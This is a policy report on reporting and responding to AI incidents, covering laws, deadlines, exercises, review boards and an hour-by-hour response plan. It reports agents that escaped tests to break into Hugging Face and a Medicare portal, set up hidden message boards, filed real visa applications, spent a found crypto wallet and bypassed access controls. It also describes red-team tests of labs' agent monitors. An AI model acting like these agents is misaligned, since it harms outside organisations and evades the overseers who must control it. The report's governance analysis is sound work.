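A staged rule for AI misuse could start with a one-page notice within 24 hours of a reasonable belief that someone is using the model to cause serious harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also proposed a 24-hour deadline in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025).

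### The Hugging Face breach

Two control incidents in the summer of 2026 show how the laws work in practice. Both involved break-ins that a criminal could have carried out with the same model, though neither was a case of misuse.

The first victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it through flaws in its system for handling uploaded datasets (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). On July 21, OpenAI said the agent was its own and had gone rogue during a security test. Reuters reported that President Trump's top technology adviser had received a briefing by July 23 (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*).

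The public therefore learned about the attack from the victim, and found out whose agent it was five days later. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. That fits the wording of SB 53, because the agent had escaped its test environment and broken into another company but hadn't killed or injured anyone.

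OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI does not give the date, so it is unclear whether the notice met the code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require the developer to share what it learned with other labs.

The federal government had even less in place. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (September 2026) reported that the White House's new plan for overseeing powerful models had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models caused before their release. Labs test their most capable and least restricted models before release, so the plan left out some of the most likely sources of incidents.

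### The Medicare portal breach

The second victim, Services Australia, found out much later. The agency runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
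| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check. |
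| September 15 | The agency confirms that the flaw is real. |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach. |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The news took another nine days to reach the top of the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

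Any of the deadlines in the first table would have helped if it had applied to OpenAI and started on August 12. With California's 15-day deadline, the email would have been sent two weeks earlier, and with a 24-hour limit, four weeks earlier. But the incident again wouldn't have triggered SB 53, because nobody was hurt. A typical cyber law wouldn't have helped either, because it would have put the duty to report on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. No deadline could have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about it either.

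OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The delay was still dangerous, because the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Services Australia could have started repairs in August if it had received one paragraph describing the problem.

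OpenAI's explanation is a good argument for staged reports. The company wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and news coverage. It is reasonable to want to be thorough, but the first message shouldn't wait for a full investigation. A two-stage rule would have let OpenAI send the warning in August and the full account in September.

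An authority can also waste an early report. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, though the agency had a security operations center working around the clock. OpenAI shares the blame because it sent an urgent notice to a public tip line and didn't follow up by phone. Governments should give labs a phone number that is answered at any hour, like the one at Australia's national cybersecurity agency.

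### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government reacted more forcefully when the affected system was its own. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic disclosed the false Philadelphia police tip around the same time.

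The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up about two weeks earlier, told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force called this process "not optional" in its statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

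It isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force cited an agreement that AI companies had signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". But one of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies under existing consumer protection law. A lab would therefore be unwise to ignore the demand, even if it isn't a law.

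Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The members put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

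Michael's system will need much more precise instructions than "immediately". Users jailbreak popular models all the time, mostly to get something silly or mildly offensive, and reporting every case would make the system useless. Control incidents may also be common. Dempsey (2026), in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a count of tens of thousands of cases of similar misbehavior across several labs. If labs must report all of these, they will have to decide for themselves which to leave out, and each will probably choose a definition that suits it.

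The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued the day after the meeting partly solves this problem. It limits control incidents to "significant" actions and provides channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near-misses. But it doesn't cover misuse by people. For misuse, Michael could start with a short list of cases, such as an ongoing attack on critical infrastructure, credible help toward a biological weapon, or the theft of a model's weights. The system could require a phone call within hours for those cases and a weekly summary for ordinary jailbreaks.

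### GovAI's proposals

GovAI would extend reporting laws in several directions. It proposes that US states and the EU:

- require developers to report near-misses;
- cover models in training, testing and internal use;
- order independent investigations of the most serious cases;
- make it easier to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which records developers must keep;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
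- check that developers fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

The second proposal is the easiest to defend. The Hugging Face breach started in a test and the Medicare breach involved an internal agent, so a law limited to public products would not have covered either. Better tracing would have helped in July, when five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's. The fifth proposal matters because OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records, and might never have found it if it had deleted them after 30 days.

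Near-misses are harder to handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm but didn't, and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. Under a definition that broad, every phishing message that a lab's filter blocks might count, possibly thousands a day. A law could reduce the number of reports by requiring one only when every safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm. The Philadelphia tip, which only the police website's spam filter stopped, would have to be reported. Developers could send most near-misses in a monthly batch, since nobody has to act on them right away.

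GovAI concentrates on accidents caused by AI systems, and several of its proposals would help less with ongoing misuse. An independent investigation, for example, can take months. For misuse, the most useful change would be to require a short first report as soon as a developer reasonably believes that serious harm is under way. Even that would cover only developers that can see what their users are doing. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models often can't, and argue that New York should also collect reports from businesses that deploy AI systems.

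### When a report becomes evidence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that the same details would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible and to file as late as the law allows.

Those lawyers can point to the Hugging Face case. Dempsey reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, less than two weeks after it had identified its agent, telling it to keep its records because it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20. California's issued one on September 30 demanding details of the incident, although the state had already decided that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

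Despite the investigations, disclosure may not have been a mistake for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and investigators might eventually have traced the agent to OpenAI, which would have made silence look much worse. A company has a stronger incentive to hide an incident when nobody outside it knows, as in the Medicare case.

The US government has moved from threatening companies toward protecting those that report attacks. In November, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). A White House memo dated December 7 then gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the legal risk of making them (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026). Companies would still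 have to fix the flaws they report.

The memo's protection may be limited. It covers incidents that a company has no legal duty to disclose, and a federal memo can't stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. Reports also conflict on whether the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information is still in force. Stan writes that Congress let its protections lapse in January 2026, while EconoTimes described the law in November as nearing its end. A lab should ask its lawyers whether the law still applies before relying on it.

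Critics of legal protection rightly worry that a careless company could report an incident just to escape the consequences. Victims would then lose their best evidence and perhaps their compensation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* favors protecting companies that take part in a reporting system. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit up front and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give a company something to lose by staying silent, though it would have to be large to matter to firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

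CIRCIA has a better compromise. Courts can't admit a company's report to CISA as evidence, and regulators can't base a penalty solely on what it contains. Plaintiffs can still demand the company's original logs and emails, so the company can report frankly but can't use the report to shield its other records. Under NIS2's simpler rule, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability.

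An AI law could copy the CIRCIA approach but give a company the protection only if it reported honestly and within 24 hours of reasonably believing that serious harm had occurred or was under way. The company could correct an early mistake without losing the protection, but would lose it for concealing something it already knew. Under that rule, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would not have been protected, because it came at least 29 days after the security team recorded the breach.

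## Exercises before an incident and reviews after it

Response teams run exercises to find faults before an incident and write reviews afterward to find the ones the exercises missed. For example, a practice message sent to Services Australia's tip inbox a month before OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal would have shown, without any harm, that urgent emails could sit there unread.

### How a tabletop exercise works

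In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through an invented incident. The organizers write the story and split it into "injects", pieces of news that a facilitator reads out on a schedule. The decision-makers say what they would do with the staff and tools they really have. A note-taker logs each decision, who made it and how long it took. At the end, the group lists the gaps it found and assigns someone to fix each one by a deadline.

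A lab could build an exercise around thieves who are using a hospital's stolen API key:

| Minute | News the players receive | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A security company emails to say the key is being used in attacks | Whether the email reaches someone on duty |
| 20 | The incident manager on call doesn't answer | Whether the deputy knows they may act |
| 40 | The hospital's appointment system turns out to use the same account | Whether anyone can cancel the key without pausing the account |
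| 70 | A reporter asks why the other victims haven't heard from the lab | Who warns victims, and what they may disclose |

A tabletop exercise can't show whether cancelling a key works, because nobody touches a real system. That takes a live drill, in which someone uses the real control and times it. An engineer might issue a dummy key, cancel it and see how long it keeps working. If the tabletop players assumed one minute and the key keeps working for 40, they need a different plan.

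### Cyber Storm and the election rehearsals

The US government has run a large cyber exercise called Cyber Storm every few years since 2006. Agencies, states, companies and foreign partners respond to simulated attacks, mostly from their own offices. The 2010 exercise tested the national plan for cyber incidents while it was still a draft, which is a good time to test a plan because it is easier to change.

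The organizers also publish what they learned so that people who weren't there can use it. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) is the after-action review of the ninth exercise. CISA both runs the exercise and writes the report, which has a section on "key achievements" near the front, so the account is probably generous.

Platforms rehearse for elections too. In August 2020, *The New York Times* reported that Facebook employees were walking through post-election scenarios, including one in which President Trump used the site to falsely claim victory. Executives discussed a "kill switch" for political advertising, and Facebook stopped those ads when the polls closed. The company was less prepared for ordinary users organizing in groups, as became clear within days with Stop the Steal.

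An exercise can also teach people to expect the wrong thing. In September 2020 the Aspen Institute, a think tank, ran a tabletop exercise about an invented leak of documents concerning Hunter Biden. The participants were platform staff and journalists, including Yoel Roth of Twitter. The next month Twitter blocked the *New York Post*'s laptop story as hacked material. The exercise may not have caused that mistake, because officials were giving similar warnings. But the organizers could have added a second version in which the documents had not been hacked, and made the players explain how they would tell the two cases apart.

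### Do exercises shorten real responses?

The evidence for exercises is thin. In IBM's 2023 survey of organizations that had suffered data breaches, those with a response team and a tested plan took an average of 252 days to find and contain a breach, compared with 306 days for those with neither. Exercises can't be credited with the whole 54-day difference, because the comparison mixes the effect of having a team with the effect of testing the plan. An organization that can afford a response team and regular tests can probably also afford better alarms.

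A big company could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of its on-call teams to rehearse, then giving every team the same surprise drill six months later and comparing their times. This experiment would be cheap and would also show whether the benefit fades.

For now, the main argument for exercises is that they find faults. A team can justify checking its contact details without a controlled trial, since more than one in ten of the first Heartbleed warnings bounced.

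### AI exercises since 2024

CISA held the first US government tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident on June 13, 2024. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) reports that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that they met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and that participants said an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. FedScoop reported that one aim was to agree on vocabulary, since some of the companies were new to this kind of work.

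The agency ran the exercise through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a program for working with companies on cyber threats. A second tabletop later that year tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The final playbook came out in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for AI developers, providers and users on voluntarily sharing information with the agency and its partners.

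This was a sensible way to write a playbook, but the exercises covered only part of the problem. Both dealt with cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system", so a fraud ring that uses a normally working model to write scam messages would fall outside their main subject. The playbook also depends on people at CISA, which has lost nearly 30 percent of its staff since the playbook came out, so labs should test their contacts there again.

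Two tests in 2026 were closer to live drills. A staff member at METR, the AI evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. They were checking how well a lab would catch its own agents misbehaving, but planting misuse campaigns would test a lab's investigators in the same way.

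A lab would need quite a few of these tests before it could trust the result. If investigators catch every one of *n* planted campaigns, the highest miss rate that is still plausible (at 95 percent confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That figure is 45 percent after five campaigns and 14 percent after 20. It applies only to campaigns like the planted ones, and real criminals may be more inventive than the testers.

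OpenAI could test one of its new rules with a surprise drill. When one of the company's most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could send a realistic fake alert about an expendable test run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and check whether the run stops by 3:30.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Cybersecurity had no equivalent of a plane crash investigation until 2022, when the US Cyber Safety Review Board began work. President Biden had created the board by executive order, with senior officials and experts from outside government as members. It reported publicly on major incidents but had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to answer its questions. The Biden administration asked Congress for limited subpoena power in 2023 but did not get it.

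The first review, published in July 2022, covered Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. A flaw in it, made public in December 2021, let attackers take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organizations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it couldn't be sure there had been none, because victims had little obligation to report them.

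The most useful review for a lab is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key from 2016 to forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. They got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. The review concludes that the intrusion was preventable, and gives enough dates for outsiders to follow the response.

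| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The hackers start getting into mailboxes. |
| June 15 | The State Department's security staff notice unusual access to its email. |
| June 16 | More alerts go off, and the department contacts Microsoft. |
| June 26 | Microsoft discovers that the hackers are using passes signed with its own key. |
| June 27 | Microsoft raises the incident to its highest level of urgency. |

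The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the staff investigated anyway. They could do so only because the department paid for a premium license that included the necessary records. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such records at no extra charge.

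Microsoft then took 11 days to give the incident its top rating. Staff first assumed the hackers were using stolen passwords or infected computers, which would have limited the problem to one customer. A lab could make the same mistake by treating a new jailbreak as a problem with one account. It should rate an incident according to the worst explanation that fits the evidence, and lower the rating later if that explanation is ruled out.

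The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation for the theft of the key. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. By the date of the board's report, eight days later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

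It is harder to judge whether the review made Microsoft safer. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), Rob Joyce, a member of the review board, pointed to significant security work at the company. But Microsoft had announced its main security program in November 2023, months before the report, so the hack and the bad publicity probably account for some of that work.

The board's weakness was that it depended on the administration in power. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, which had exposed the government's failures as well as the company's, but the board reviewed Log4j instead and never published a SolarWinds review. On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The dismissal memo described this as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according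 to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025).

At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telephone companies. A former member said in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that any new members would probably have to start that review from scratch. Another said the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation.

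### Who writes the review

The reviews that appear in this report differ in who wrote them and how the public got to read them.

| Review | Who wrote it | Could the reviewers compel evidence? | How the public saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingHealth, 2019 | A government-appointed committee | Yes | The government published it |
| Irish health service, 2021 | A consulting firm the service hired | No | The service published it |
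| Microsoft, 2024 | The Cyber Safety Review Board | No | The government published it |
| Facebook and Stop the Steal, 2021 | Facebook employees | No | BuzzFeed News published a leaked copy |

Facebook's task force was frank about the company's failures, perhaps because it was writing for colleagues. Every lab should write internal reviews, which can be faster and blunter than public ones. But Facebook could have ignored the task force's recommendations without anyone noticing, and other platforms couldn't learn from the report until someone leaked it. Leaks also tend to make later internal reports more guarded. Labs would do better to write a frank version for staff and promise in advance to publish a shorter one with the same dates and findings.

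### OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI came fairly close to that in August 2026. It published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a full technical report, and METR and Redwood published a separate investigation of the models' behavior the same day. The post includes embarrassing details that a purely promotional account would have left out.

The worst case involved a missed warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw one of the agents using an improvised message board and reaching the Internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and on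 July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's response looks quick when measured from the security alert on July 19. It began stopping the tests that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and made its role public on July 21. But its own staff had seen a sign of trouble in late May, and the company took more than seven weeks to act effectively on it. As at SingHealth, most of the delay fell between when someone first saw a sign of trouble and when someone with authority understood it, so a review should record those two times separately.

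The company also ran its current monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned monitoring on for those tests. This check is useful in any review because it shows whether a tool failed or wasn't running. But an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looks like, and OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation.

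### The 19 published cases

OpenAI had been slower to disclose less dramatic incidents. In early September, outside researchers reported that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't told the public and promised rules for future disclosures, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated such behavior "largely as a research question".

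OpenAI published six cases under the new rules on September 16 and had 19 on its disclosure page a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

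The cases are useful for learning why agents misbehave because they quote the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI marks the most serious cases as critical. In the hospital case, OpenAI also disclosed that the automated grader had marked some of the agent's answers as correct, which might encourage the same behavior in later training.

They are less useful for learning how well OpenAI responds. The unauthorized payment happened on June 26, and Forlini reports only that OpenAI discovered it in September, so detection took at least 67 days. Forlini doesn't say who decided what to do about it, or how long that took. The government website is also unnamed, so its other users can't check whether they were affected.

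The total doesn't show how common such incidents are either. By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case can affect many organizations, so the number of notifications doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding dozens of cases. METR had the same difficulty when it collected 44 incidents from several companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies often publish very little about an incident, and that METR can't rule out much worse ones that companies didn't report or catch.

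All 19 are control incidents. The closest equivalent for misuse by people is the threat reports that labs publish when they choose to. These reports contain much more about the criminals than about the lab, and even Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign leaves out when the attacks began.

Labs could fix much of this by giving six times for every serious case:

- when the harm began;
- when a person or system first saw a sign of it;
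- when someone recognized it as an incident;
- when someone gave the order to act;
- when the harm stopped;
- when the lab told the victims.

Publishing these times would help criminals very little, especially after a delay of a few months. It would let outsiders see whether a lab is getting faster, which is currently almost impossible.

### Should reviewers be able to compel evidence?

A company that investigates itself decides how far the investigation goes. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The article also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the Hugging Face investigation to a plane crash investigation in which the manufacturer limits what investigators may examine. The article concluded that a regulator should be able to investigate and demand evidence.

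It is disputed whether OpenAI limited the outside investigation. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked the company whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. The senator's need to ask is a fair argument for compulsory powers, because readers of a voluntary investigation can't easily tell what the company held back.

METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company has commercial reasons to refuse some of that access.

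The best argument against subpoena power is that the Cyber Safety Review Board did well without it. Microsoft cooperated fully and still got a scathing report. A company that expects a subpoena may also send lawyers to every interview, and engineers who would have talked freely may say as little as possible. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the US government and would have looked terrible if it had refused to cooperate. A smaller lab, or one whose incident nobody knows about, would be under much less pressure.

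Aviation investigators can compel evidence and still encourage candor. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, but it looks for causes rather than punishing anyone, and courts can't admit its reports in lawsuits for damages. CIRCIA similarly keeps companies' own reports out of court. An AI board could work the same way, but the protection would have to bind state investigators too, given how quickly attorneys general pursued OpenAI.

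A more practical objection is that few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and many of those who do work for the labs or hope to. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar problem, since its first deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft. Members with a conflict should step aside, but in a field with so few large companies, that could leave the board short of experts.

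Investigations are also slow compared with AI development. The Microsoft review took about seven months, and a lab may replace the model involved in an incident in that time. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first. An AI board could release the basic facts within 30 days, including the six times above, and explain the causes later. With three teams each taking four months per case, it could finish only nine cases a year and would have to leave most incidents to the labs.

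The most serious objection to the board investigating misuse is privacy. The board would mostly need the lab's own test records to investigate a control incident, but it might demand customers' conversations to investigate misuse. A government could abuse that power to read what its critics had typed. The board should therefore start with the lab's alerts, decision logs and staff messages, which are enough to show who knew what and when. It should need a judge's approval to see a customer's conversations.

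On balance, a board with compulsory powers seems worthwhile if it reserves them for a handful of the worst cases. Congress should create the board by statute, give its members fixed terms, and let it choose its own cases. Otherwise the board could avoid incidents that embarrass the government, as critics suspected with SolarWinds, or a single memo could end it in the middle of an investigation.

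## The first 24 hours, worked hour by hour

The person who takes the first call needs a plan, because a review published months later will come too late to help. Since 2025, writers in government, industry and research have proposed several plans for AI incidents. Most of these plans weren't written with a criminal gang in mind, but a lab facing one could still use parts of each.

### Four plans for AI incidents

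Apollo Research's plan gives the government the largest role. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) wants developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. The developer must report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.

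This definition suits live misuse better than one based on deaths or damage, because a claim can fail before anyone gets hurt. If a lab has written that its safeguards stop criminals from hacking with its agent, a single gang getting past them is enough to meet the definition. Ortega acknowledges that the definition also gives the lab a reason to claim as little as possible. One remedy would be for the agency to review each case before the model's release. But Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and an analyst could easily get stuck on that question at midnight. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) makes the related point that a complicated definition gives attackers more time.

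The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for security teams at organizations that run AI systems. The framework sorts incident response into six functions, from setting policy to recovery, according to the summary in *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026). Most of the threats in that summary are attacks on the AI system itself, such as poisoned training data, so the organization is usually the victim.

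The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are for control incidents. The last plan, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), is an early proposal posted on a forum to invite criticism. It covers puzzling model behavior, such as when a model may have written a working exploit and evaded its monitors.

| Plan | Main subject | First steps | Who hears about it |
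|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Threats to national security from released models | Check the event against the lab's safety claims | A government agency within 24 hours, which then warns the targets |
| CoSAI | Attacks on an organization's AI systems | Bring security, legal and engineering staff together to investigate and contain | Vendors, under duties set in their contracts |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Agents that act without instructions | Collect evidence and shut down the activity | Affected parties, the government and the public |
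| Xiyue | Unexplained and possibly dangerous model behavior | Save the records and pause access | Outside evaluators on day one, perhaps other labs on day two, the public on day three |

All four plans schedule much of the work before the incident, and all depend on good records. Hengesbaugh also advises companies to add AI incidents to their existing response plan instead of writing a separate one. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) likewise treats AI response as an extension of existing procedures. This is good advice for a hospital, whose staff may have rehearsed for ransomware and shouldn't have to work out which plan to follow because the attacker used an AI agent.

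### Saving evidence or stopping the attack

The plans seem to disagree about what to do first. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarizes the October practices as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. Xiyue also puts preserving evidence first. But Spearhead's *Security Incident Response*, one company's checklist for cyberattacks, begins with stopping the attack by any means necessary, even turning off a data center, and lists forensic analysis tenth.

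Most of this conflict is only apparent. Xiyue would have the lab pause access and save the records in the same six hours. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to build ways to end an agent's activity quickly, so the steps on their list needn't be done in order. Lehigh University's *Security Incident Response Procedure* puts preserving evidence ahead of restoring service, but that doesn't mean evidence comes before stopping an intruder.

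Whether evidence survives a pause depends on where it is stored. A lab keeps its conversation records on its own servers, and pausing an account needn't delete them. Exceptions include an agent's working memory and its current session, which Hengesbaugh warns may soon be lost. The lab should therefore build a pause control that copies these automatically. If attackers make six attempts an hour, taking ten minutes to copy the data allows one more attempt, while studying the attack for six hours before any pause would allow 36.

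Turning off an infected hospital computer would erase the evidence in its memory, but staff can often disconnect it from the network and leave it running.

### Who may act, and who hears first

The plans differ more seriously over authority. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be personally involved when a company pauses or restarts a project. Six weeks later CISA, one of the agencies behind that guidance, gave network defenders nearly the opposite advice. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells them to name in advance the people who may carry out preapproved, tested containment steps.

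Both can be right, because a delay does much more harm in some cases than in others. A lab can usually wait for an executive before restarting something, and probably should. In July, OpenAI's staff let tests resume without knowing about the agents' message board. A few questions from a senior person might have brought it up. But an analyst who needs to pause an account during an attack shouldn't have to wait for an executive.

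The plans also allow too much time before anyone warns the targets. In Ortega's example, a lab discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to an electricity grid's employees. The lab blocks the attacker, gathers details and phones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency then warns the grid. That is well within the 24-hour limit, but employees could have been opening the emails all that time. The lab should have made a one-minute call first. Lehigh requires staff to notify the head of information security as soon as they suspect an incident, and to call a named backup if that person is unavailable.

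*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports. But it is voluntary, so a victim can't insist on either.

Other labs have little to do in any of these plans. Ortega brings them in weeks later, when the agency orders new safety tests, and Xiyue has officials consider warning them on the second day. Ortega also leaves two large questions for later research: how a lab discovers misuse and what to do about open-weight models.

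### An invented case

The following case is invented but plausible. CISA's alert reports many US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in, including at critical infrastructure organizations.

At 2 p.m. on a Saturday, an extortion group starts using four accounts on a lab's agent to try to break into hospitals, making six attempts an hour. One hospital notices and calls the national CERT, which finds signs that the attacker is using the lab's agent. The CERT phones the lab at 10 p.m., which is hour 0.

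The group has already made 48 attempts by then. The number it makes after the call depends on the lab:

6 attempts an hour × 3 hours = 18

6 attempts an hour × 30 hours = 180.

Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds. The faster lab allows about one more break-in, and the slower lab allows nine. Either way, the group has probably got into two or three hospitals before the lab hears anything, and closing the group's accounts won't remove it from the hospitals' networks. The CERT therefore has to start phoning hospitals while the lab is still looking for accounts.

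| Hour | Lab | CERT and regulator | Other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (10 p.m.) | The duty officer takes the call, matches the CERT's details to one account and saves its records | The CERT gives the times of the attempts and where they came from | Nothing yet |
| 1 (11 p.m.) | An analyst has paused that account, is looking for others, and has sent the CERT a list of the hospitals it targeted | The CERT phones the hospitals on the list | Nothing yet |
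| 2 (midnight) | The incident manager reviews three linked accounts and orders the lab to stop them all by 1 a.m. | The CERT tells the lab which attempts succeeded | Duty officers get a short warning and start searching |
| 4 (2 a.m.) | Staff check that the agent has stopped and look for replacement accounts | The CERT asks hospitals whether the attempts have stopped, and the regulator gets a few lines from the lab | Each lab reports whether it found a match |
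| 8 (6 a.m.) | A rested shift takes over and tightens a filter | The CERT warns every hospital in the country and helps those with intruders | Labs watch new accounts and add findings to the shared case |
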